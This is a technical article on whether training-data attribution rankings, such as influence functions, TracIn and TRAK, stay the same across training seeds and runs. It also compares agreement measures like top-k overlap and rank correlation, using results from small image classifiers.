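# Reproducibility of influential-example rankings across seeds and training runs

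## Attribution scores, rankings and the randomness of training

Training-data attribution methods in machine learning trace what a trained model does back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method gives every training example a score for one particular output of the model. Sorting the examples by score produces a ranking, and people treat the top entries as the examples most responsible for the output. Researchers use these rankings to explain errors, find mislabelled or maliciously planted data, and choose data for later models. But training a neural network involves random choices, so the same data and settings yield a somewhat different network each time, and the ranking can change with it.

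*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) describes an image classifier that labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that counted most against the right answer showed an antelope beside another animal but were labelled as the other animal. An engineer could act on such a finding. But suppose she takes the ten highest-ranked images, then retrains the network with a new random seed as a check. The network makes the same error, but the new top ten includes only six of the original images. She now has fourteen suspect images and no obvious way to tell which of them caused the mistake.

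The query is the test input, or more broadly the behaviour, whose influential training examples we want to find. Here, it is the antelope picture. A run is one complete training of a model, with one draw of every random choice. A seed is a number that fixes random choices in a run, such as the starting weights or the order of the data.

### How the methods compute a score

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, $q$ is the query and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights after training. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ grows as the model's prediction on $z$ gets worse, and its gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. In most of the formulas below, a positive score means that the training example lowers the loss on the query. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call such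 examples proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

Leave-one-out influence is the most direct definition:

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i,q)=L(q;\theta_{-i})-L(q;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ are the weights after retraining without $z_i$. If the loss on the query rises without the example, the example was helping. A full ranking takes one retraining per training example, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible. The definition also leaves open how to handle the random choices in retraining. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, use the same starting weights for both training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, remove an example by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which keeps the other examples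 in their places in the training sequence.

Methods called estimators approximate influence with less compute by not retraining the model for every example. The six below each use one or a few trained models.

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, start by calculating how far the model's best-fitting parameters would move if one training example were given very slightly less weight rather than deleted.

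$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i,q)=\nabla L(q;\theta)^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Where it curves little, the other training examples constrain the weights less and the weights move farther, so the inverse of $H$ scales up those directions. The gradient of the query then converts the movement into a change in loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derived the formula, with $\lambda=0$, assuming that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessian may have no usable inverse. The damping term $\lambda I$ addresses this by adding a constant to the curvature in every direction; Koh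 and Liang set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for a small convolutional network. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, and the choice affects the order of the list. Some papers, including that of Nguyen and colleagues, put a minus sign in front of the formula, which reverses the ranking, so anyone comparing rankings from two pieces of software should check the sign first.

Grad-Dot drops the curvature altogether and multiplies the two gradients:

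$$I_{\text{GD}}(z_i,q)=\nabla L(z_i;\theta)^\top\nabla L(q;\theta)$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the reasoning for a single training step. A step on $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, which to a first approximation lowers the loss on the query by $\eta$ times the product above. Grad-Dot therefore estimates how one more step on the example would change the query's loss, not how leaving the example out of training entirely would have changed it.

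Grad-Cos divides the same product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$I_{\text{GC}}(z_i,q)=\frac{\nabla L(z_i;\theta)^\top\nabla L(q;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(q;\theta)\rVert}$$

Only the angle between the gradients then affects the score. This matters because some outlying training examples have very large gradients, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that methods of this kind overestimate their influence. Both heuristics come from the gradient-based notion of similarity in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021).

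TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the whole course of training. In its idealised form one notes, every time a training step uses $z_i$, how much the loss on the query fell, and adds up the falls; over all training examples these sum exactly to the total fall between the start and the end of training. That would require knowing the query while training is under way. The practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, with learning rates $\eta_c$:

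$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i,q)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_c)^\top\nabla L(q;\theta_c)$$

With only the last checkpoint, the checkpoint version of TracIn ranks examples exactly as Grad-Dot does. The idealised score depends on when a run visited each example. The checkpoint version ignores this timing, which Garima and colleagues describe in a footnote as in a sense an improvement, since the order of visits changes with every run. They also point out that TracIn can differ from leave-one-out influence. If the data contain two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, even though the two together had a large effect.

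Representer points use only the last layer of the network. Let $f_i$ and $f_q$ be the activations that feed into that layer for the training example and the query, and $o_i$ the class scores that come out of it for the training example:

$$I_{\text{RP}}(z_i,q)=\alpha_i\,f_i^\top f_q,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\gamma n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i;\theta)}{\partial o_i}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Yeh and colleagues proved that if training with this penalty has reached a stationary point, the class scores for the query are exactly the sum of these terms over all training examples. An example has a large influence when the network represents it similarly to the query and the gradient of its loss is still large. Each term measures a contribution to a class score rather than to the loss, so a positive value means the example supports that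 class, whether or not the class is correct. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer so that it reproduces the network's outputs.

TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network by a simpler model that behaves almost the same near the final weights. The replacement is a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and for logistic regression a good approximation to leave-one-out influence has long existed. For a single network the score is

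$$I_{\text{TRAK}}(z_i,q)=g_q^\top (G^\top G)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i),\qquad g_z=P^\top\nabla f(z;\theta)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of $z_i$, $f$ is the logarithm of the odds of the correct label, and $G$ stacks the vectors $g_i$ of all training examples. $P$ is a matrix of random numbers that compresses each gradient, which may have millions of entries, into a much shorter vector while roughly preserving the products between gradients. The factor $(G^\top G)^{-1}$ does the work of the inverse Hessian, and $1-p_i$ gives more weight to examples the network has not yet fitted. The full recipe averages the ingredients over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and then shrinks small scores to zero. Park and colleagues added the averaging because differences that come from the seed are, by definition, differences the training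 data cannot explain.

### What differs between two runs

Some models do not have the engineer's problem. Koh and Liang traced the errors of a logistic regression that predicted hospital readmissions for children to four children in a training set of 20,000 patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. A strictly convex loss has one best set of weights, so any run that reaches it identifies the same four children. A neural network's loss has many low points, and where a run ends up depends on the following choices.

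- Starting weights. The software draws them at random before the first step.
- Data order. Training passes through the examples in a shuffled sequence, often with a fresh shuffle for each pass, so an example may come early in one run and late in another.
- Batch composition. Each update uses a small group of examples, and the shuffle also decides which examples share a group. One could in principle reorder the groups without mixing their members, but an ordinary reshuffle changes both.
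- Dropout and augmentation. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each step; augmentation randomly crops or flips the images.
- Hardware. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers affects the sum, and with thousands of threads at work that order depends on timing.

Unlike the other sources of randomness, hardware is not controlled by a seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, could only switch hardware randomness off, which reduced speed by about 15%. Switching it off works within one type of processor, but according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), it does not make results match across types. When *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything else constant, runs on CPUs matched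 exactly, while runs on GPUs diverged within 100 steps. Small differences can grow during training. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the finished models varied nearly as much as they did with all the other sources combined.

The contribution of one source of randomness can be measured by giving each source its own seed, then varying one seed while holding the others constant. Karthikeyan and Søgaard did this for influence scores, with starting weights and data order. They also varied the batch size, which is a setting rather than a random draw. A "seed" does not always control every source of randomness. In the code behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of vision-language models, the seed controlled starting weights and dropout but not shuffling, so the runs with all three seeds used the same data order.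 *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate names, with a "train seed" for the starting weights and a "data seed" for the order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also uses language models that differ in only one of the two.

An estimator can add its own randomness after training has finished. TRAK draws a random projection matrix, and TracIn may use one too when the gradients are too long to store. Whether influence functions add randomness depends on how one handles the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang describe an iterative solver that uses all the training data, and a faster approximation that samples training examples at random and averages over repeats. More computation on the same model, such as a wider projection or more samples and repeats, reduces this noise but not the noise from training.

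### Three ways of repeating an attribution

"Repeating" an attribution can mean three things. The least demanding is to recompute the scores on the same saved model, where the lists can differ only because of the estimator's own randomness and, very slightly, rounding. Grad-Dot draws no random numbers, so it returns practically the same list every time, but this is not evidence that the list would stay similar if the model were retrained.

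One can also compute the scores on another checkpoint of the same run. The two checkpoints have different weights, but they started from the same initial weights and share most of their updates. If their rankings agree, the ranking is stable within that run, but another run could still produce a different one.

The remaining possibility, and the subject here, is to compute the scores on an independently trained model, using the same data and settings but new random choices from the beginning. The engineer did this with her antelope. Two such lists may differ because the estimator is noisy or because the two networks depend on different examples, and we can't tell which from the lists alone.

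Published stability figures often combine variation between training runs with variation between checkpoints of the same run. Nguyen and colleagues take the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs and treat all fifty as samples of the same random process. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), on models for tabular data, measures stability over "seed and checkpoint variants" together, but it rightly separates repeatability from agreement between estimators. Influence functions and TracIn estimate different things, so each can return a stable list while the two lists differ.

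### Which uses need a reproducible list

The need for reproducible rankings is clearest when someone plans to retrain a model, and the standard case is removing harmful data. An engineer deletes or relabels the images on her list, but the repaired model will come from a new run, so she needs to know which images would do harm in that run. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that mislabelled examples should be harmful to other models too, not just to the one that produced the scores. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, add that when an example looks critical in one run and irrelevant in the next, nobody can say whether a cleanup deleted the right data. Selecting helpful data for a new model raises the same problem, since the list has to hold for a model that does not exist yet.

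For these purposes, it is natural to rank examples by expected influence, which is an example's influence averaged over the randomness of training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) express the idea more generally, with a dataset determining a distribution of possible models and each run being one draw from it. Most of the literature leaves out this randomness for simplicity. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) acknowledge that the seed can significantly affect an example's influence, but they treat the seed as fixed to keep the notation readable.

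Explaining one fixed model is different. A person who wants to contest a decision has an interest in the model that made it, and what its siblings would have decided may be beside the point. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution and show what separates it from the usual kind. Let $f_s$ be the model's output on the query after training on altered data with seed $s$, and $\hat f$ the output that an attribution method predicts. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits in two:

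$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f-f_s)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}_s[f_s]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}_s(f_s)$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but the second comes from training randomness and is the same for every method. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by holding the starting weights, the data order and everything else constant, so that only the data varies. Their method then computes a metagradient, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines as a gradient taken through the entire training procedure. Its $i$-th entry gives the response of the query to a tiny change in the weight of example $i$. The same calculation on a second model with another seed may well return a different list, and each list can be correct for its own model.

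In practice, people rarely apply an explanation of one model to that model alone. Yeh and colleagues' finding about the antelopes explains a single classifier's mistake, but it reads as a statement about the dataset, and the obvious next step is to correct the labels and retrain. The list of influential examples then has to hold for a model other than the one it came from.

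## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Each of the engineer's two runs gives every training image a score for the antelope picture. Let $s_i$ be the score of example $i$ in one run and $s'_i$ its score in the other, with $n$ examples in the pool. Several measures summarize the agreement between the two sets of scores as a single number, and their results can differ greatly for the same pair of runs. Some use every example in the pool, while others use only the top-ranked examples from each run.

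### Correlation over the whole pool

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(s'_i-\bar s')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s'_i-\bar s')^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. When the scores come from two independent repetitions of the same procedure, their correlation is called the reliability of the procedure. Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every score in the second run is three times as large as in the first, $r$ is still 1, which suits anyone who only needs the order. But a few very large scores can dominate it. If one example in a pool of 10,000 scores 100 in both runs, and all other scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.5 because of that one example.

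Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. The outlier now counts only as rank 1, and the correlation in this example drops to about zero. But Spearman correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and it treats a move of 100 places the same at the top of the list as in the middle. If the examples ranked 1 to 100 in another pool of 10,000 trade places with those ranked 101 to 200, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.99999, even though the two top-100 lists have no members in common.

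Kendall's $\tau$ compares examples two at a time. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) defines it as the share of all pairs of examples that both rankings put in the same order, so two random rankings score 0.5. The more common version rescales this share to run from −1 to 1. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret than Spearman correlation, but it also mostly reflects examples that nobody will look at, because nearly all pairs in a large pool include one.

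### Overlap between the top lists

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked examples in one list that are also among the $k$ highest in the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the two top-k sets,

$$o=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) report top-$k$ overlap alongside Spearman correlation in *Make Every Example Count*, with $k$ set to a tenth of the pool. They took the idea from Karthikeyan and Søgaard, who reasoned that people mostly care about the highly influential examples. Top-$k$ overlap ignores the order within each list, the size of the scores, and how far an example fell when it dropped out, so a slip from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ lowers the overlap as much as a fall from first place to last.

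Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared members by the number of examples in either set. Two lists of length $k$ that share $ok$ members contain $2k-ok$ different examples between them, so

$$J=\frac{o}{2-o}$$

The engineer's top-ten lists share six of their fourteen distinct images, which gives an overlap of 0.6 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. For two lists of equal length, each measure can be calculated from the other, but Jaccard similarity is lower when the lists partly overlap. Lists that share half their members score only 0.33. The conversion works for a single pair of lists but not for averages. If one pair of runs has an overlap of 0.2 and another has 1.0, the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.56, whereas converting the mean overlap of 0.6 gives 0.43. Panda and colleagues' consistency score is the average Jaccard similarity over pairs of runs, so it can't be converted to a mean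 overlap this way.

Two unrelated lists still overlap by chance. Each member of the first has a probability of $k/n$ of appearing on the second, so the expected overlap is $k/n$. Two random top-10% lists share 10% of their members on average, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. Two random lists of ten images from a pool of 50,000 would share 0.002 images on average. If the engineer's pool is that large, her six shared images are far more than chance would produce, but that doesn't help her with the eight images that appear on only one list.

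Researchers who study the stability of feature selection, where the ranked items are input variables, have long corrected for this. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), the most widely accepted measures in that field are Jaccard similarity and Kuncheva's index. The latter is

$$\kappa=\frac{o-k/n}{1-k/n}$$

after a little rearranging. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists, which makes it possible to compare lists of different lengths. It does not bring back the order within the lists. Rank-biased overlap, which *Consensus measure of rankings* (2017) describes among the alternatives, partly does so by weighting shared members according to depth, so that agreement near the top counts for more. The analyst then has to choose how quickly the weights fall off.

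### Variation of one example's score

The coefficient of variation follows a single example across any number of runs. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of its scores over the seeds and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation,

$$\mathrm{CV}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{|\mu_i|}$$

Panda and colleagues computed the coefficient of variation over three seeds and averaged it over the top $p$ percent of examples, for various values of $p$. A low value means that a score varies little relative to its size. But the coefficient ignores how an example's score compares with the others, which determines the ranking. If all scores lie between 99 and 101, every coefficient is around 1% or less, but the order may be completely different in each run. Conversely, if every score triples from one run to the next, every coefficient is at least 0.5, even though the ranking is unchanged.

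An example whose scores average close to zero has a very large coefficient because the denominator is small, so a few unimportant examples can dominate an average over the whole pool. Adding the same positive constant to a set of positive scores also lowers every coefficient without changing the ranking. This makes the measure risky for comparing estimators, as Panda and colleagues do when they compare their own method, f-INE, with LESS, a variant of TracIn based on cosine similarity. For each example, f-INE computes many estimates and keeps the one that is largest in magnitude. This tends to push scores away from zero and could lower the coefficient even if the ranking were no more stable.

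### How a high correlation can go with a modest overlap

Suppose that the two runs' scores for a query are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\alpha=k/n$ be the fraction of examples on the list, and $t$ the cut-off that this fraction exceeds. The expected overlap is the probability that an example above the cut-off in one run is also above it in the other:

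$$o(\alpha,r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_t^\infty \varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{rx-t}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. If an example scores $x$ in one run, its score in the other run has mean $rx$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the factor $\Phi$ is the probability that the second score is also above the cut-off. The integral averages this probability over all examples on the first list. The author calculated the following values from this formula.

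| Correlation between runs | Top-10% overlap | Top-10% Jaccard similarity | Top-1% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

At a correlation of 0.8, which most fields would consider strong, the top-10% lists differ in almost half their members and the top-1% lists in more than half. Even at 0.99, a tenth of the top-10% list changes. For Gaussian scores, Spearman correlation nearly equals Pearson correlation (0.79 when $r$ is 0.8), so the table can be used for either.

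Personnel researchers have long used the same quantity. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) tabulates the share of applicants with the best test scores who would turn out to be satisfactory workers, given the correlation between test score and job performance. When the employer hires the top tenth by test score and only the top tenth by performance are satisfactory, this share is the top-10% overlap. The tables give 0.32, 0.56 and 0.78 for correlations of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

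Overlap falls so quickly because many members of a top list are only just on it. An example drops out when its score changes by more than its margin above the cut-off. When $r$ is close to 1, the share of members lost is approximately

$$1-o\approx\frac{\varphi(t)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

Because of the square root, the two top-ranked sets differ in some members even when the scores are almost perfectly correlated. At $r=0.99$, the difference between an example's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14, about a seventh of the standard deviation of the scores themselves, and many examples lie that close to the cut-off.

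Shorter lists agree less because the factor $\varphi(t)/\alpha$ is larger for them. This factor is the density of examples at the cut-off divided by the fraction on the list, and it rises from 1.75 for the top 10% to 2.67 for the top 1%. Half the members of the top 10% lie within 0.36 standard deviations of the cut-off, compared with 0.25 for the top 1%, so the same amount of noise displaces a larger share of the shorter list. Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance, also falls at $r=0.8$, from 0.51 for the top 10% to 0.37 for the top 1%, so differences in the chance level do not account for the lower agreement.

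Most examples that are in the top tenth in one run but not in the other still rank near it in the other. Taylor and Russell's tables also cover lists of unequal length. At a correlation of 0.8, 56% of one run's top tenth are in the other run's top tenth, 79% are in its top fifth and 90% are in its top 30%. An engineer who has time to inspect more images could therefore use a longer list from the second run to check a short list from the first.

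Zuk and colleagues derived a similar result for a noisy ranking compared with the true one, and concluded that top-list overlap is much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's $\tau$. Part of this difference comes from the scales of the two measures. At a correlation of 0.8, two runs put 80% of all pairs in the same order but share 56% of the top tenth. By chance, they would put 50% of pairs in the same order and share 10% of the top tenth. The gap is much smaller, at 0.59 against 0.51, when both measures are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. For the top 1%, the gap remains large after rescaling, at 0.59 against 0.37.

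*Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (Balkema and Nolde, 2009) starts from a result that Sibuya proved in 1959. For Gaussian pairs with any correlation short of a perfect one, extreme values in one coordinate become unlikely to coincide with extreme values in the other further into the tail. If $k$ stays fixed while the pool grows, the probability that the two top-k lists share even one member goes to zero. The decline is slow, and at a correlation of 0.8 the top-0.1% lists still share about 26% of their members, by the same calculation as in the table. Even so, a top-ten list from a pool of millions is a much harder test than one from a pool of a thousand with the same correlation.

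Gene rankings from cancer research offer a check of the Gaussian assumption on real data. The genes are ranked by how well their activity predicts a patient's outcome, and the noise comes from the limited number of patients. The three researchers who wrote *Ranking Under Uncertainty* had predicted that two such lists would need 500 to 800 patients each to reach 20% overlap. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled data from more than 1,300 patients and found a mean overlap of 16.6% at 600 patients, which agrees well with the prediction.

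Attribution scores fit the Gaussian calculation less closely. Bejan and colleagues computed self-influence, the influence of an example on the model's loss on that same example, in two runs of a translation model. With gradients from the network's first layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.727 and the top-10% lists shared 41% of their members. With gradients from the last layers, the correlation was almost the same, 0.726, but the lists shared 51%. The Gaussian calculation gives about 50% for both. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, compared stale scores with recomputed ones and found Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, while the top tenth lost 10 to 22% of its members.

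Scores with heavy tails, where a few examples score far above the rest, should depart most from the Gaussian table. Balkema and Nolde show that for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, extreme values do tend to occur together. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, for example, four children far outscored every other patient, so only enormous noise could push any of them out of the top four, whatever it did to the rest of the ranking. The Gaussian table is therefore a useful reference for scores that tail off smoothly, but it underestimates agreement where a clear gap separates the top examples from the others.

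### Overlap without correlation

Two top-10% lists can also overlap well above chance when the correlation between the full sets of scores is near zero. For example, a pool of 10,000 examples might contain 2,000 with large scores and 8,000 with small scores that are pure noise. In every run, each large score keeps its size but is positive or negative with equal probability. About 1,000 of the large scores come out positive, and these examples fill the top 10%. Each of them has an even chance of being positive again in the next run, so the two lists share about half their members, five times the chance level. But both Pearson and Spearman correlation are about zero, because an example's score in one run gives no information about its sign in the other.

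An overlap of one half is close to the 0.56 that goes with a correlation of 0.8 in the Gaussian case, but there most of the missing examples fall just below the cut-off, whereas here they fall to the very bottom of the ranking. If someone deleted the 1,000 most harmful examples according to one run, about 500 of them would be harmful and 500 helpful by the next run's scores, so the deletion would bring no net benefit by those scores.

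Two further comparisons show that the runs agree on which examples matter to the query but not on the direction of their influence. The top list of one run shares about half its members with the bottom list of the other, which should hardly happen if the scores agree. When the examples are ranked by absolute score, the top 2,000 are the same in both runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results for influence functions look similar, with correlations near zero and 26% of the top tenth shared, although unstable signs are only one possible explanation.

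### What a report of agreement has to state

Reporting both a correlation and a top-$k$ overlap gives more information than either alone. A reader can interpret the overlap only if the report gives both $k$ and the size of the pool, because the top 100 may be a tenth of the data or a millionth. Since agreement depends on $k$, it is better to report the overlap at several values. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does this for a related problem. It compares which input features different models rely on and reports the overlap at 5, 10, 20 and 25%.

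The overlap between two rankings should be reported alongside the overlap expected by chance. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) measures the overlap between the training images credited for different generated pictures, and its table includes a row for random lists, which overlap by 2.0%. Ranking images by similarity with the model CLIP gave an overlap of 5.9% on one dataset, which would look like almost none without that row but is about three times the chance level. These overlaps are between queries, so they do not measure reproducibility, but the same row would be just as useful in a comparison of runs.

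A report also has to state which random choices varied and which items were ranked. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives Jaccard similarities "across seeds" of 0.25 to 0.67 at $k=5$ and 0.38 to 0.54 at $k=20$. The seeds determine which 2,000 prompts are used for evaluation, so the comparison measures sensitivity to the prompts, not to training. The ranked items are 75 features, not training examples. At these similarities, two top-5 lists share two to four features, and two top-20 lists share 11 to 14, compared with about five by chance. The range at $k=5$ is wide partly because the list is so short that replacing one feature changes the overlap by 20 percentage points.

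The number of runs matters for the same reason. If the expected overlap of two top-ten lists is 0.56, the lists from a single pair of runs could easily share four members or seven. More runs help, but less than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share runs. Four runs make six pairs, and one unusual run affects three of them. A report should therefore give the number of runs as well as pairs.

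Most published figures are averages over queries. An average overlap of 0.5 can mean that every query keeps half its list, or that half the queries keep nearly everything while the others keep almost nothing. In the second case an engineer could trust some of her lists, provided the report shows the spread. The report should also state whether the correlation was computed separately for each query and then averaged, or computed once over the scores of all queries together. Some queries have higher scores than others across all training examples, for instance because the model's loss on them is more sensitive to any change in the weights. If the same queries have high scores in both runs, pooling the scores produces a high correlation even when the order of the training examples within each query is random.

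## Agreement across runs in small image classifiers

Karthikeyan and Søgaard raised the problem of unstable rankings in 2021. Earlier work had shown that influence functions respond strongly to the damping term, but to their knowledge nobody had shown that influence functions and other estimators are also sensitive to starting weights, data order and batch size. Their networks were small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly and train many copies.

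### The experiment with digits and letters

Karthikeyan and Søgaard used two datasets. The first contained zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images, half of each digit, and 200 test images. The second contained the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, with about 800 training images and 200 test images. A simple convolutional network classified 95 to 100% of the images correctly. Every test image served as a query.

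For the starting weights, they trained networks with four different seeds and held everything else fixed, which gave them six pairs of networks. For each pair and each query, they compared the two sets of scores by top-10% overlap, Spearman correlation and Pearson correlation, and then averaged the results. They did the same for the data order and the batch size. These are the results for starting weights and data order on MNIST, where the top 10% is a list of 100 images:

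| MNIST | New weights: overlap | Spearman | Pearson | New order: overlap | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 26% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| TracIn, idealised | 55% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 79% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Representer points | 62% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 84% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grad-Dot | 59% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 82% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
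| Grad-Cos | 55% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

And on CoMNIST:

| CoMNIST | New weights: overlap | Spearman | Pearson | New order: overlap | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 27% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, idealised | 45% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 63% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 70% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Representer points | 64% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 78% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
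| Grad-Dot | 63% | 0.91 | 0.62 | 75% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Grad-Cos | 35% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For every estimator except idealised TracIn, new starting weights changed the list more than a new data order did. A new batch size had about the same effect as a new order. On MNIST, the lists from before and after the batch size change overlapped by 30% for influence functions and by 72 to 80% for the checkpoint version of TracIn, representer points and the two gradient heuristics. Idealised TracIn has no result for batch size because it assumes training on one example at a time.

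### What two classes do to the numbers

With only two classes, the chance overlap of 10% is too low a baseline. If a method ranks every image of the query's digit above every image of the other digit, but orders the images randomly within each digit, both runs take their top 100 from the same 500 images. The two lists then share 20% of their images on average, and the full rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. All of that agreement comes from telling a zero from a one, which these networks do almost perfectly in any run.

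The high correlations in the tables overstate how stable the top-ranked examples are. Grad-Cos on CoMNIST has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between runs with different starting weights, but their top 10% lists share only 35% of their examples. In a two-class network, the gradients of examples from the query's class tend to point the same way as the query's gradient, and those from the other class tend to point the opposite way. The cosines therefore probably cluster near 1 and −1. If so, the correlation mostly reflects which cluster each example falls in, while membership of the top 10% depends on tiny differences within one cluster.

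Grad-Dot on MNIST departs from the Gaussian calculation in the other direction. For a Spearman correlation of 0.66, the calculation gives an overlap of about 45%, but the lists shared 59%. This is likely because the networks fit most of the zeros and ones so well that these images' gradients are close to zero. Their order is then largely noise, which lowers the Spearman correlation, while a few poorly fitted images with large gradients stay near the top in every run.

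With a new data order, idealised TracIn has an overlap of 19 to 22%, about what a method would achieve by recognising the class alone. Influence functions have slightly more overlap, at 26 to 33%, but class recognition cannot explain their overlap, because it would also produce a substantial correlation, and theirs is close to zero.

### Whether all methods are extremely sensitive

In their abstract, Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe all the methods as "extremely sensitive" to starting weights, data order and batch size. Their results support this for influence functions, and for idealised TracIn when the data order changes, but not for representer points with a new data order on MNIST, where the lists share 84 of 100 images and the Spearman correlation is 0.98. Their conclusion fits the evidence better because it adds that some methods are more unstable than others.

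Even the more stable methods are too unstable for some purposes. With new starting weights, no estimator kept more than 64% of its top list on either dataset. Deleting one network's top 100 images would therefore have removed at least 36 that were not on the next network's list, though many of them may have ranked just below the cut-off.

Retraining from scratch changes both the starting weights and the data order. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also compared 50 pairs of networks that differed in both, as a baseline for the averaged scores they propose. On MNIST, the overlap was 29% for influence functions, 22% for idealised TracIn, 62% for the checkpoint version and 68% for representer points. The last two figures are five to seven points higher than with new starting weights alone. Extra randomness should not increase agreement, so the increase is probably due to chance, and differences of this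 size between the estimators in the tables deserve little weight. The gap between influence functions and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

In the same study, the most stable estimators were the worst at finding deliberately planted examples, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer a method. Leave-one-out influence was even less reproducible than the influence functions that are supposed to approximate it. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, evaluates estimators on two small image classifiers by measuring how well their scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. It reports that this measure varied little across five training seeds, except for methods that performed very poorly. However, a method's highest-ranked examples can change between runs even if its scores predict equally well in each.

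### Consistency scores for f-INE

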